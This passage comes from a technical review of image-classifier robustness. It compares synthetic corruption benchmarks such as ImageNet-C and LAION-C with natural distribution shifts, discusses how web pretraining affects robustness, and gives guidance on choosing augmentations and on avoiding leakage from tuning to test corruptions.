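Many of the settings were synthetic, including the ImageNet-C corruptions, stylized pictures and adversarial attacks. Seven used only unmodified images. ImageNetV2 is a new test set collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. ObjectNet shows objects at unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. Two sets of video frames, one from YouTube, each account for two of the seven: accuracy on single frames, and accuracy on the worst of several neighbouring frames that look alike to a person. ImageNet-A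 consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

A network that does better on ordinary ImageNet images usually does better on these sets too, with no special robustness. The 78 ordinary networks followed this trend closely. On ImageNetV2, their clean accuracy predicted almost all of the variation in their scores (r² = 1.00 to two decimal places), and on ObjectNet r² was 0.95. Taori and colleagues therefore define a network's effective robustness as its accuracy beyond what the trend predicts:

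ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of network f on the standard test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the new images. The trend, β, is a straight line fitted to the ordinary networks' accuracies after converting them to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose one network scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the new images, while another scores 90% and 76%. If the trend predicts 68% for the first and 80% for the second on the new images, their effective robustness is +7 and −4 points. The second network is slightly more accurate on the new images, but less accurate than the trend predicts from its standard test score.

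A method can raise effective robustness and still make a network less accurate on the test images. On one of the tests with neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 points above the trend, but the ResNet-50s among them were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without adversarial training. Taori and colleagues call this difference in accuracy relative robustness, and they argue that a useful method should improve both kinds of robustness.

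By this standard, hardly any of the robustness methods helped on the natural tests. Excluding ordinary networks, effective robustness to image corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (r = 0.24), and the correlation on ObjectNet was about zero. The main exception was training on much more data, but this helped only some networks, and by about two points at most on ImageNetV2.

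The results were more encouraging for augmentation on single video frames, where the correlations with corruption robustness were 0.61 and 0.52. On the YouTube frames, training a ResNet-50 on JPEG compression raised its accuracy by 6.3 points, and training on Gaussian noise raised it by 4.0. Both networks were well above the trend. Online video is usually compressed, which may explain the gain from JPEG training, though Taori and colleagues leave the question open. The gains did not extend to the other natural tests.

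### Paintings, toys and real blur

Hendrycks and colleagues replied to an early version of this argument in the paper that introduced DeepAugment. They collected new natural test sets, two of which contain changes that augmentation might help with.

ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories, including paintings, cartoons, origami, embroidery, sculptures and toys. ImageNet's annotators were told to leave such images out. Hendrycks and colleagues searched mainly on Flickr, with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon". Paid annotators then picked out the correct images, and graduate students checked the result.

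Real Blurry Images is a much smaller set of 1,000 photographs from 100 categories. The team found them by searching Flickr for a category's name and the word "blurry". The set allows a direct comparison between real blur and the four synthetic blurs in ImageNet-C.

The table gives the error of ResNet-50 on each set. The clean column uses ordinary photographs from the same 200 categories as ImageNet-R.

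| Training | Clean | ImageNet-R | Synthetic blur | Real Blurry Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 62% | 56.9% |
| Stylized ImageNet and photographs | 8.9% | 58.5% | 61% | 56.7% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45% | 51.7% |

Every augmentation helped on both natural sets, and DeepAugment with AugMix helped most. On ImageNet-R, the combination lowered the error by 10.7 points while the clean error hardly changed, so better general accuracy cannot explain the gain. Taori and colleagues added the same network to their collection and calculated its effective robustness on ImageNet-R as 10.2 points. ResNet-152, a larger network without special augmentation, had an error of 58.7%, about the same as AugMix alone.

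However, ImageNet-R is a less independent test than it seems, because it contains paintings and Stylized ImageNet repaints photographs in the styles of paintings. Stylized ImageNet's gain of 5.4 points on ImageNet-R may therefore come partly from the kind of overlap that inflates scores on ImageNet-C. ImageNet-R also tests robustness to unfamiliar styles rather than to damaged photographs.

Real Blurry Images is a more relevant test for someone with a poor camera. The methods that did best on synthetic blur also did best on real blur, which supports using synthetic corruptions to rank methods. However, the gains were much smaller on real blur. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error by about 20 points on synthetic blur but by only 7 on real blur, and AugMix alone lowered it by about 11 and 4. So a little over a third of the gain carried over, though this share is rough because the two tests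 differ in their categories and blur strength.

The set also has only 1,000 photographs, so each error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The difference of 0.2 points between AugMix and DeepAugment could easily be due to chance. The improvement from combining them is more convincing.

### Shop fronts and clothing

The other two sets show where augmentation does not help. StreetView StoreFronts contains Google Street View pictures of businesses, sorted into 20 types. The networks trained on 200,000 pictures taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a new camera system. Each test set had 10,000 pictures that differed from the training pictures in year, camera or country.

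In DeepFashion Remixed, a network must name all the garments in a photograph. The 48,000 training pictures show garments at medium size, partly hidden, and from the side or back. Each of the eight test sets changes one thing: the size of the garment, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when the network ranks garments that are present above those that are absent.

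| Training of ResNet-50 | Shop fronts, familiar conditions (error) | Shop fronts, France (error) | Clothing, familiar conditions (mAP) | Clothing, changed conditions (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2% | 56.7% | 77.6 | 55.1 |
| Speckle noise | 28.5% | 57.4% | 78.9 | 55.8 |
| Style transfer | 29.9% | 59.3% | 80.2 | 57.1 |
| AugMix | 26.6% | 55.4% | 80.4 | 57.3 |
| DeepAugment | 30.5% | 59.1% | 79.7 | 56.3 |

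The error was roughly twice as high on French shop fronts as on North American ones, whatever the training. AugMix lowered the error on French shop fronts by 1.3 points, and the other three methods raised it. Those three also raised the error on North American shop fronts, so they seem to have been a poor choice for this task in general. Training on noisy or strangely coloured images does not prepare a network for the different architecture and signs of French shops.

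Changing the camera or the year had little effect on error. With the older camera, the ordinary network's error rose only from 27.2% to 28.6%, so there was little lost accuracy for any augmentation to recover.

On clothing, every augmentation raised the score under changed conditions, but raised it at least as much under familiar ones. The ordinary network lost 22.5 points when conditions changed, and the AugMix network lost 23.1. Even random erasing, which covers part of each training picture, gained only 1.4 points on heavily hidden garments, less than style transfer did.

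*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) reports a similar problem with pictures of objects from around the world. Networks improved at most 40% as fast on these pictures as on the usual ImageNet robustness tests, and the performance gap between regions tripled across the range of models. Neither the common robustness methods nor larger networks and datasets closed this gap.

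### Why the two teams disagreed

The measurements conflict less than the conclusions. Taori and colleagues tested DeepAugment with AugMix themselves, confirming the gain on ImageNet-R and finding another on single video frames. They found no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Hendrycks and colleagues found no substantial benefit from augmentation on ImageNet-A, or on photographs of shop fronts and clothing.

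Much therefore depends on which natural images are used for testing. ImageNetV2 contains mostly ordinary photographs, so it barely tests how well a network handles noise or blur. Hendrycks and colleagues also point to later work that found statistical biases in how its creators chose the images. Accuracy falls by 11 to 14 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, but correcting for those biases reduces the drop to an estimated 3.6 points. Poor results on ImageNetV2 are a good reason to doubt that robustness to corruptions extends to every kind of change in the images, but they are little evidence of how a network handles real noise or blur.

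Hendrycks and colleagues overstate their case in the other direction. They call their results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, although the direct evidence about real corruptions comes from 1,000 blurry photographs. They also set out to refute the claim that robustness methods cannot help with natural changes, but Taori and colleagues claimed only that the methods of the time gave little or no consistent benefit on the available tests.

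Mintun and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two results. Robustness to a synthetic corruption should carry over to a real one that looks similar, and the two teams used different synthetic and real images. This fits the gains on real blur and the failure on French shop fronts. But Mintun and colleagues did not study real corruptions, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

Applying the distance measure MSD to real photographs would take some care, because it requires the same picture with and without the corruption. A blurry photograph on Flickr has no sharp version to compare it with, and a photograph of a French pharmacy is not an altered version of a photograph of an American one.

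### Can a synthetic score predict a natural one?

The choice of synthetic corruptions affects how closely a benchmark's results track robustness to natural distribution shifts. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* sorts 40 corruptions into six categories, so that training on one corruption tends to help with others in its category. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici built thousands of small benchmarks from these corruptions. For each benchmark, they measured how well the robustness of 21 models on it correlated with their robustness on five natural datasets, including ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

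For benchmarks with six corruptions, the average correlation rose from 0.67 when the corruptions came from two categories to 0.72 when they came from all six. Benchmarks that drew too heavily on some categories had lower correlations. The best design took three corruptions from each category and reached 0.75, while ImageNet-C and its companion ImageNet-P averaged between 0.65 and 0.70.

Laugros and colleagues found that ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P both had correlations above 0.85 with ImageNetV2, while Taori and colleagues had found only 0.24 for corruptions. Much of the difference is probably due to how they measured robustness. Laugros and colleagues used the number of points a network loses on the new images, whereas Taori and colleagues first removed the part that clean accuracy predicts. A more accurate network may lose fewer points on both kinds of test without any special robustness.

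A comparison with real weather has the same weakness. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on the same set of street photographs. They compared the networks' scores on the 15 standard corruptions, at severity 3, with the networks' scores on real driving pictures taken in fog, in rain, in snow and at night.

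| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the average score is a reliable stand-in for performance in real conditions, at least for comparing networks. This conclusion seems too strong, because they did not separate robustness from general accuracy.

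The results for single conditions also make it less clear that resemblance explains the transfer. Synthetic frost, which lays a picture of ice over the photograph, predicted performance in real fog much better than synthetic fog did. Synthetic snow was a very good predictor, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that it looks different from real snow to a person. If resemblance matters, it may be resemblance in a network's features, which people can misjudge by eye.

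Even a high correlation across networks would not show that training on a synthetic corruption helps with the real one. Earlier researchers had found that accuracy under changes of colour, such as saturation, strongly predicted accuracy on video. Taori and colleagues report that a network trained on changes of saturation lost only 1 point of accuracy under them, compared with 12 for an ordinary network, but lost 18 points on neighbouring video frames, where the ordinary network lost 19.

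Tests of the methods themselves on natural weather are less encouraging. *OOD-CV* (2021) introduced natural photographs in which the weather, the background or the object's shape, pose or texture differs from the training pictures. Of these changes, unfamiliar weather harmed image classifiers most. *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used an extended version covering ten kinds of object and found that existing robustness methods had only marginal effects and sometimes made results worse.

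### Photographs from a real camera

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, tested augmentation on damage that a camera produces. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed each one many times, with the ceiling lamps on or off. They also varied the shutter speed, aperture and ISO setting, which controls the sensor's sensitivity and adds noise when high. The resulting set, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

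They then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways, sometimes replacing half of the training images with real photographs from a separate part of the set. The table gives the accuracy on 200 categories.

| Fine-tuning | Clean | ImageNet-C | Real camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| With simple colour changes | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| With colour changes, AugMix and DeepAugment | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
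| Crops and flips, half real shots | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| All augmentations, half real shots | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Adding AugMix and DeepAugment to the colour changes raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points but lowered it on the real photographs by 1.3 points. Training on real photographs raised accuracy on the real photographs by 6.2 points and did not lower it on ImageNet-C. These results are the most direct evidence so far that a gain on the benchmark can fail to carry over to real photographs.

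This is only one experiment, and it used few original pictures for fine-tuning. By contrast, in another comparison by Baek and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix from the start scored 61.4% on the camera photographs, against 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. However, they list the augmented network as pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, so the augmentations may not explain the whole difference.

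The kind of damage may also matter. The screen is flat and the pictures on it do not move, so the settings probably produce more dark, washed-out and noisy images than blurred ones. AugMix leaves out brightness and contrast changes, which could seriously limit its usefulness for badly exposed photographs. Leaving them out keeps the benchmark fair, but that reason doesn't apply in practice. Baek and colleagues also acknowledge that photographing a screen doesn't fully capture how light falls on solid objects.

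ImageNet-ES could help settle the question Mintun and colleagues raised, because every photograph in it has a clean original. Researchers could measure the distance between each camera setting and each augmentation, then check whether the closest augmentations help most.

Changing the camera settings had a larger effect than changing the training. The ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy was 32.2% with automatic exposure and 80.1% with the best manual settings. Baek and colleagues chose those settings because they gave the highest accuracy on the test photographs, so the gain would be smaller in practice. Someone who controls the camera may still do better to adjust its exposure before retraining the network.

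## Models pretrained on web images that already contain corruptions

Most of the networks described so far learned only from ImageNet, so researchers could check which alterations had gone into the training images. Many current models start from far larger collections. CLIP, for example, learns to match images with their captions, and open-source versions train on sets such as LAION-400M, which holds about 400 million captioned images collected automatically from the web without human filtering. A network pretrained this way has learned from blurred, grainy and badly compressed images before anyone chooses an augmentation.

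Corruptions in web images make it hard to apply the rule against training on the test corruptions. Nobody ran ImageNet-C's code during pretraining, but the model may still have seen similar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues found that a network can learn from rare examples, so even a small share of corrupted images could matter. If only one LAION-400M picture in 10,000 contained strong noise, the training set would still include about 40,000 noisy pictures.

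### LAION-C

Li and colleagues built LAION-C from six distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic divides the picture into a grid and replaces each tile with part of another photograph of a similar colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short line segments in its original colours.
- Geometric Shapes covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 overlapping circles, squares, stars and other figures.
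- Stickers pastes 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs over the picture.
- Luminance Checkerboard changes the brightness of the squares in a 14×14 grid, in a checkerboard pattern.

The test set has 131,040 images, made by applying each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs. The photographs cover 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair. The study tested 58 models on these images.

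### Is ImageNet-C closer to web images?

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that ImageNet-C resembles the training data of web-trained models more closely than LAION-C does. For the simplest, they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage. This shows that the training data contains such pictures, but not how common they are or whether they are as badly damaged as the test images.

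They also found that the models' accuracy levelled off on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C but still varied widely on LAION-C. This is weak evidence that LAION-C's corruptions were unfamiliar to the models, because a test can be difficult for other reasons. Li and colleagues set the highest strength so that either people or a particular vision transformer would do no better than guessing. At that strength, the geometric shapes cover about 93% of the object and the stickers about 92%, so even a network that had often trained on such pictures would have little left to recognise.

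The third comparison uses FID, a distance between image features, which were computed here with a CLIP network. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. This is better evidence than the scores because it doesn't depend on classifying the images correctly. But severe corruption probably also raises the distance, and a CLIP network may have learned to ignore common corruptions, which would make ImageNet-C look closer.

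FID also compares the overall distributions of two image sets, so it can miss a small number of close matches. The distance between averages was a poor predictor in Mintun and colleagues' experiments for the same reason. LAION could contain thousands of photo mosaics and pieces of glitch art and still be far from LAION-C on average. Li and colleagues based their Glitched distortion on a publicly available program, so similar pictures may well be online already.

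The evidence makes it likely that LAION-C is less familiar to these models than ImageNet-C, but it doesn't show that any of the six distortions is entirely new to them.

### Training on the new distortions

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions, to check that the distorted images still contained enough information to be classified. The model had already trained on about two billion LAION images and then on ImageNet.

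| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Undistorted | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the strongest Vertical Lines corruption from 19.4% to 90.0%, so those images still contain useful information. The Stickers result is less certain because the paper's separate figures for the five strengths average 45.4% before fine-tuning and 61.0% after, a much smaller gain than the one in the table. The separate figures for Geometric Shapes don't match the table either.

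The experiment also shows that LAION-C can leak into training data just as ImageNet-C did. A team that trained on mosaics and vertical lines could get an excellent score without making its model robust to anything else. Li and colleagues ask researchers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, but similar images could still enter a future web collection by accident, so the benchmark may become less useful over time.

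### People against the best models

If web-trained models were robust only because they had seen the corruptions before, they should do badly on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues compared them with 19 people, who completed 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. In each trial, a person looked at a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose one of the 16 categories. The practice pictures had different distortions from the test pictures, so people couldn't get used to the test distortions beforehand.

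The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. EVA and EVA-02 are large vision transformers, and GPT-4o is a general-purpose multimodal model from 2024. The "best person" row shows the highest human score on each distortion, so it combines scores from several people.

| | Mosaic | Vertical Lines | Glitched | Luminance Checkerboard | Geometric Shapes | Stickers | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
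| Average person | 50.8% | 43.6% | 71.0% | 53.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 47.0% |
| Best person | 58.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 55.2% |
| EVA | 48.8% | 53.6% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% | 67.5% |
| EVA-02 | 53.6% | 58.2% | 78.2% | 93.6% | 76.4% | 40.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.8% | 45.4% | 65.1% | 80.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% | 54.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0% | 18.8% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% | 19.9% |

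The best models did much better than the best people overall, but their lead comes from three of the distortions. On the other three (Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched), EVA-02 averaged 63.3% and the best people averaged 64.0%.

These results count against the claim that exposure explains everything. The strongest models are far more accurate than ResNet-50 on pictures that are probably rare in any training set. Web data may not be necessary for a fairly good score. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, a curated set of about 14 million images, scored 47.1%, about the same as the average person.

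However, the models may not be recognising the objects as people do. Li and colleagues found that people and models made mistakes on quite different pictures, and they suspect that some models use the background still visible between the stickers. They also suggest that masked image modelling, a kind of pretraining in which a network fills in hidden parts of its training pictures, may help with covered objects. If so, part of the advantage comes from another overlap between training and test. But this explanation is incomplete, because BEiT v2, which also learned this way, scored 43.8% on Stickers and only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes.

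A smaller experiment gave the opposite ranking. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, six people sorted photographs covered by partly transparent geometric masks into ten categories, with no time limit. They stayed above 93% accuracy at every opacity and beat all five models tested. At the highest opacity, even the best models misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people got right. The time limit and the type of mask may explain much of the difference between the two experiments' results, so neither experiment supports a general claim that models or people are more robust.

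ImageNet-C also remains informative about which models are better. Across 40 models that scored at least 60% on it, the rank correlation with LAION-C (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, which means the two tests put about 83% of model pairs in the same order, ignoring ties.

### Removing similar images from the training data

Removing the familiar images and retraining the model tests the effect of exposure more directly. Two studies did this for drawings, paintings and other renditions like those in ImageNet-R, and reached different conclusions.

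Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, started with about 200 million LAION images and added the ImageNet training set. For each picture in a test set of sketches, they removed every LAION image that was more similar to it than any ImageNet training image was. Removing these 8.3 million images lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained network with the same clean accuracy would be expected to score about 14%. They concluded that very similar images were not the main reason for CLIP's success.

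However, the filter left many other sketches in place, and the network could still learn something about sketches of dogs from a remaining sketch of a cat. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained a classifier to separate ordinary photographs from renditions. With it, they found at least 11 million renditions in a training set that the earlier study had filtered against six test sets at once.

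They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that the classifier had identified as natural photographs, and compared it with versions trained on equally large sets that included renditions. They also used the classifier to remove misplaced pictures from the test sets.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
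| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when they were removed from training, while accuracy on photographs didn't fall. The loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. This is strong evidence that exposure to a style matters, even when the training set contains no close copies of the test pictures. Training on photographs also helped, since networks trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

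The same probably applies to corruptions to some extent, but these experiments didn't remove noisy, blurred or compressed photographs. That would be harder than removing sketches, which are usually easy to tell from photographs, because compression damage ranges from invisible to severe and many web images have at least a little. LAION-C avoids the problem by making new test images, but it can't show how much of a model's score on ImageNet-C comes from exposure.

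### Data, size and current image encoders

More web images don't automatically make a model more robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It measured how often altering an image made a model misclassify it after classifying the original correctly, and averaged this error rate over six kinds of test, including ImageNet-C. When data and model size were analysed together, a tenfold increase in data was associated with an error rate only about 0.5 percentage points lower, and a tenfold increase in model size with one about 12.5 points lower. The largest version of DINOv2, trained on 142 million curated images, did best.

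These figures come from comparing existing models, which also differ in design and training. They concern the amount of data rather than the number of corrupted images in it, so they don't rule out an effect of exposure to corruptions.

*DINOv3* (2025) gives more recent ImageNet-C results. Each pretrained network was left unchanged, and only a simple classifier was trained on its features, using the ordinary ImageNet images.

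| Pretrained network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9% | 31.2 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 |

It is unclear from the results table whether the last column is raw error or mCE, so its scores can safely be compared only with one another. They show that ImageNet-C can still separate strong models on all 1,000 categories. DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 differ by less than a point on clean images but by more than ten on corrupted ones. Model size alone doesn't explain the ranking. Web-DINO is as large as DINOv3, and EVA-CLIP, which came last of these six, is more than twice as large.

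How familiar a model is with a corruption may also depend on the corruption's severity. In *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal image features, Gaussian noise visibly lowered CLIP's accuracy from severity 3 onward, and shot noise did so from severity 4. Of 19 corruptions, these were the only two that lowered accuracy consistently across different networks. The web contains many grainy photographs, but probably few as noisy as the more severe test images.

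Exposure to a corruption also doesn't necessarily teach a network to ignore it. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work by Ramos and colleagues, who found that visual features encode how a camera took a picture and how software processed it. These traces can affect the model's prediction more than the subject does. Augmentation trains a network to give a noisy toucan the same label as a clean one, whereas a web caption may describe the picture as grainy, which encourages the network to detect the grain.

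### Multimodal models on damaged pictures

Multimodal models take pictures and text as input and can answer questions about an image. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight multimodal models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. It used 49 types of alteration, most at three strengths, for a total of 133 settings. Its main results are averages over nine of the models.

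A multimodal model can sometimes guess the answer from the question alone, and then damage to the picture hardly matters. Saxena and colleagues therefore also removed the picture entirely and calculated a relative corruption error:

RCE = (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without the picture) × 100%

If a model scores 90% with a clean picture, 80% with a damaged one and 40% with no picture, the damage removes 10 of the 50 points that the picture contributed, so the RCE is 20%. Pictures contributed an average of 46.7 points on MMBench, a test of visual understanding, but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, which needs more specialist knowledge. A small drop on MMMU-Pro is therefore poor evidence that a model is robust to damaged pictures.

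On MMBench, most mild alterations lowered a model's accuracy by no more than one point. Noise and JPEG compression also had fairly little effect in general, though strong shot noise lowered Gemma's accuracy by 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 for the Qwen models. Changing the arrangement of the pixels lowered accuracy more. Mild glass blur reduced it by 8.1 points, compared with only 1.6 for severe darkening, and turning the picture upside down reduced it by 10.3. The largest drops, of up to 34 points, came from upsampling and elastic distortion.

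Exposure could explain part of this pattern, since noisy and compressed photographs are common online but glass blur and upside-down pictures are not. Saxena and colleagues suggest another reason: these distortions disrupt the structure within a vision transformer's patches. They didn't test either explanation by changing the training data or the design of the network.

Mild glass blur sometimes did more harm than strong glass blur, so a model's accuracy at one severity may not indicate its accuracy at another. To compute mCE, Saxena and colleagues divide a model's errors by those of Gemma on MMBench and of a Molmo model on MMMU-Pro, so Qwen3-VL-30B's mCE of 62.9% on MMBench can't be compared with an mCE based on AlexNet.

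### Does augmentation still help during fine-tuning?

Augmentation may help less when a model is already pretrained. *InstructMixup* (2026) reports results for AugMix on pretrained networks fine-tuned to distinguish bird species and car models.

| Pretrained network | Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | With AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Birds | 79.97% | 80.63% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Cars | 87.10% | 88.54% |
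| DINOv2, small | Birds | 88.64% | 88.82% |
| DINOv2, small | Cars | 88.30% | 88.51% |

AugMix raised accuracy on clean images in all four cases, though by only about 0.2 points for DINOv2. Clean accuracy doesn't measure robustness to corruptions, so these gains don't show that AugMix made the networks more robust.

Other augmentations can be slightly harmful during fine-tuning. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) found that a vision transformer did slightly better when RandAugment was used in pretraining but not in fine-tuning. That comparison also measured ordinary accuracy.

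The evidence on corrupted images is more favourable. Wiemann and colleagues, for example, obtained their gains from AugMix by fine-tuning a transformer. *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2023) reports further robustness gains from combining augmentation with distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs, for a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. But in Baek and colleagues' camera experiment, the gain on ImageNet-C from augmentation during fine-tuning did not carry over to real photographs.

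None of these experiments isolates the effect of AugMix on a web-pretrained model facing unfamiliar corruptions. A useful test would fine-tune the same CLIP network with and without AugMix, then measure both versions on ImageNet-C and LAION-C. It should also measure the network before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can itself reduce robustness. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) compared several pretraining sets and fine-tuning methods and reached the conclusion in its title.

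When the corruption is known in advance, training for it directly may work better than a general augmentation. Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026), in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, start with two copies of a pretrained transformer. One stays fixed and processes the clean image. The other processes a badly corrupted version and learns to match the first copy's features, both for the whole image and for each patch, and its attention (how much weight it gives each part of the image). The second copy then trains on labelled, corrupted images.

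In most of their tests, this worked better than simply fine-tuning on the damaged pictures. The damage was severe, including noise with a σ of up to 0.5 and pictures missing 90% of their pixels. They trained a separate network for each type and strength of damage and tested it on that same damage. The method therefore suits a sensor with a known fault, but these results don't show how well it would work on an unexpected one.

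## Choosing an augmentation and reporting its robustness

How to train and test a robust classifier depends first on whether you know which corruptions it will encounter. If a company's cameras all produce the same grain, it can train on that grain. But a company that runs a photo app can't predict what its users will upload, so it needs an augmentation that helps with many kinds of corruption, including some that nobody has thought of, and a test that measures this.

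### When the corruptions are known

The simplest approach is to add the expected corruptions to the training images. The rule against training on ImageNet-C's corruptions is meant to keep the benchmark informative, and it doesn't apply to someone building a product. They should then claim only that the network copes with the corruptions it was trained on, at the strengths used in training.

Training on known corruptions can still go wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite one study in which fine-tuning on several blurs slightly lowered performance, and another in which noisy images caused underfitting, meaning that the network didn't learn even its training images well. A third team addressed underfitting by training a separate expert for each corruption and combining the experts, which requires knowing the corruptions beforehand.

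The test should reflect how often each corruption occurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of robustness weights corruptions by their approximate real-world frequency, but the mCE gives all 15 of its corruption types the same weight. Suppose 80% of a camera's pictures are clean, 15% have motion blur and 5% are noisy. If a network gets 90% of the clean pictures, 70% of the blurred ones and 50% of the noisy ones right, its expected accuracy is 72% + 10.5% + 2.5% = 85%.

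A few corruptions outside the list are worth testing too. Mintun and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system that performs well on the usual benchmarks but fails in glare.

### When the corruptions are unknown

A broad augmentation is the safer choice here. Mintun and colleagues found that adding many augmentations dissimilar to the corruption raised the error much less than adding a few similar ones lowered it. Including an irrelevant operation therefore does little harm, and including one that resembles an unexpected corruption can help a lot.

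A simple recipe may be enough to start with. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* reports results for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned for 20 epochs on TinyImageNet. TrivialAugment with noise and random erasing raised accuracy from 54.6% to 57.7% on the standard corruptions and from 56.0% to 57.6% on dissimilar ones. The full recipe, with stylized and synthetic images, reached 62.0% and 59.4%, a further gain of 4.3 points on the standard corruptions but only 1.8 on the dissimilar ones. The smaller gain is more relevant to someone who doesn't know which corruptions to expect.

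If images are likely to contain some noise, adding noise in patches during training may lower clean accuracy less than adding it to the whole image. In *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, adding either kind of Gaussian noise to TrivialAugment raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 86.8% to 91.0%. Patches lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points, and noise over the whole image lowered it by 0.9. The test includes Gaussian noise, so the 91.0% is not a score on unseen corruptions. On TinyImageNet, noise over the whole image did better than patches on corrupted images, though the results varied by one or two points between runs.

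### Leakage through tuning

Researchers can tune an augmentation to the test corruptions through its settings, even if it has nothing in common with them. If they try nine strengths and keep the one with the best ImageNet-C score, they have used the test corruptions to choose how to train the model.

This inflates the score in two ways. The chosen strength may suit those 15 corruptions better than others, and testing on more images would not correct that. The winning run may also have been lucky. The ImageNet-C results of Mintun and colleagues' networks varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.7 points. If nine settings were equally good and the standard deviation was 0.4, the best of nine runs would be expected to beat the average by about 0.6 points. With 30 settings, the number that Hendrycks and colleagues tried for Patch Uniform, the expected advantage would be about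 0.8 points.

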